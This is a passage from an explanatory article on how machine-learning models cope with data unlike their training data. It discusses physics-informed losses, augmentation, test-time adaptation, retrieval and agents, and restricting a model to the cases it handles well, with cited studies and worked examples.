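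The AI model was inaccurate by itself, and in the 50,000 summers it generated, even the frequency of heatwaves expected once every few decades was wrong. It was still useful as a guide because its forecasts only determined which simulations to copy, while PlaSim calculated the weather. Poor forecasts would waste computing time but need not bias the probabilities. The results are accurate for PlaSim's climate, but the study does not test how well that climate matches the real one.

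### Adding physical equations

Building an equation into a model can also help it predict outside the range of its training data, where a ReLU network tends to continue a curve as a straight line. If the developer of a model for falling objects specifies that distance is proportional to the square of time, the model has to learn only one number, and its predictions will be right as long as air resistance is negligible.

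Developers can build an equation into the model, so that every prediction obeys it, or add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × violation of the equation

The penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. A larger λ makes the equation matter more, which is harmful if the equation is wrong.

Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, reviewed 212 studies that used physical knowledge to detect faults or predict wear in machines. The studies consistently reported better predictions than conventional baselines, but the review found too little evidence for some of the other claimed benefits, including better generalisation. A lower error on batteries used in the same way as those in training does not show that a model will work under heavier use. To test that, researchers would have to leave data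 from the heaviest use out of training, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones.

Equations are also of limited use if the model can't represent the relevant process. NeuralGCM combines equations of atmospheric motion with a learned correction. In the coarse version that Hakim and Agrawal used, Hurricane Fiona's central pressure was mostly between 976 and 990 hPa, while the real storm's was about 930 to 935 hPa.

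### Augmentation and adaptation at the time of use

If developers know how the new data will differ, they can alter the training examples in the same way, which is called augmentation. A developer who expects hospitals to stain tissue differently can randomly change the colours of the training slides. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, chose alterations to suit each dataset, including the tumour slides from five hospitals, and beat the previous best scores on three datasets by 3.2 to 15.2 percentage points. The method depends on knowing which differences are irrelevant, since changing a colour that indicates disease would remove useful information.

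A model can also adapt after deployment, using unlabelled images from the new hospital. Many networks rescale their internal features with averages and spreads calculated during training. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recalculated these from distorted photographs. This lowered a standard network's error score on the photographs from 76.7 to 62.2 (an older reference network scores 100).

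This kind of adaptation can be harmful when the patients change and the scanner does not. If far more patients at the second hospital have pneumonia, the average image contains more signs of it, and rescaling to that average may hide them. Without labels, the model cannot distinguish a change in equipment from a change in how common the disease is. A few labelled cases would show whether the adaptation had helped.

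### Retrieval, tools and agents

Adapting a model can't supply some missing information, such as events after its training ended. A system can look up that information, or use a calculator or another program for exact work. Retrieval helped small models with rare words, and coding agents did far better in unfamiliar languages when they could use Python to generate the code.

Wang and colleagues argue that agentic systems are the missing approach to OOD generalisation. Their main claim is that no practical change to a model's parameters can handle certain inputs, because the answer requires information or computation that the model cannot acquire from the available data. They call this limit the parameter coverage ceiling. Under their narrow definition, an agentic system must diagnose how an input is unfamiliar, choose between responses, use an outside resource, and check the result, trying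 again if necessary. This excludes a program that always searches the web before answering.

They prove that a model with outside resources can handle every input it can handle alone, and more if the resources supply something it lacks. They acknowledge that this is true by definition. The result does not show that an agent will recognise when it needs help or choose the right resource. For example, an agent that noticed 40% of the cases it would otherwise get wrong, and solved 90% of those, would correct only 36% of its errors.

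The strongest evidence for Wang and colleagues' position would come from comparing an agent with a fixed procedure that has the same search engine, tools and computing power. If the fixed procedure did equally well, the benefit would come from the resources rather than the agent's ability to diagnose and choose. The argument would also be weaker if ordinary retraining closed most of the gap, or if agents often approved their own wrong answers. Wang and colleagues cite existing methods that have some of the four properties, but they don't claim that any system in use has all of them.

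### Restricting the task or using another method

Not using the model on the cases it handles badly is often simpler. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 2% of adults and 30% of children, and children are 5% of patients. Its overall error rate is 3.4%. Sending the children to a radiologist instead would remove 44% of the classifier's errors, and the classifier would still handle 95% of patients. This works because age is easy to check and a radiologist is available. It would not work for a group that the hospital could recognise only after a diagnosis.

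A conventional method is worth keeping if it does better on the cases that matter most. A weather service can use AI for everyday forecasts and still run a physics-based model for record winds, where the evidence for the older method is strongest. It needs to run the physics-based model even when the AI model doesn't forecast a record, because the AI model may miss one. For a large table, or one from several hospitals, a developer can train boosted trees alongside a pretrained model and compare them on data from a hospital left out of training.

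Machine learning is a poor choice when a formula gives the answer, or when the input does not contain enough information to determine it. It is also hard to justify when errors have serious consequences and nobody can obtain labelled cases from the place of use, because nobody could check whether the model worked there. A hospital in that position could run the model but withhold its predictions from doctors until enough diagnoses had accumulated to test it.

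### Coverage and extrapolation

Most of the successful remedies extend coverage. New labels, simulated storms and augmentation add missing cases to the training data, and retrieval supplies missing text when the model is used. These remedies reduce how much the model has to extrapolate, but they may not improve its performance on cases that are still missing. Regularisation and repeated text instead help a model learn more from the cases it already has.

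Physical equations and prior knowledge can improve extrapolation because they restrict what the model may predict where it has no data. LoID, the clearest example among these trials, added no training rows but on most datasets improved predictions for a population that included the missing groups. The power plant example shows the risk, since a wrong assumption has the most influence where there are no data to correct it. TabPFN also relies on assumptions, but its best results are on new rows from the same source as its labelled examples, so they show that it learns well from few examples, not that it extrapolates beyond them.
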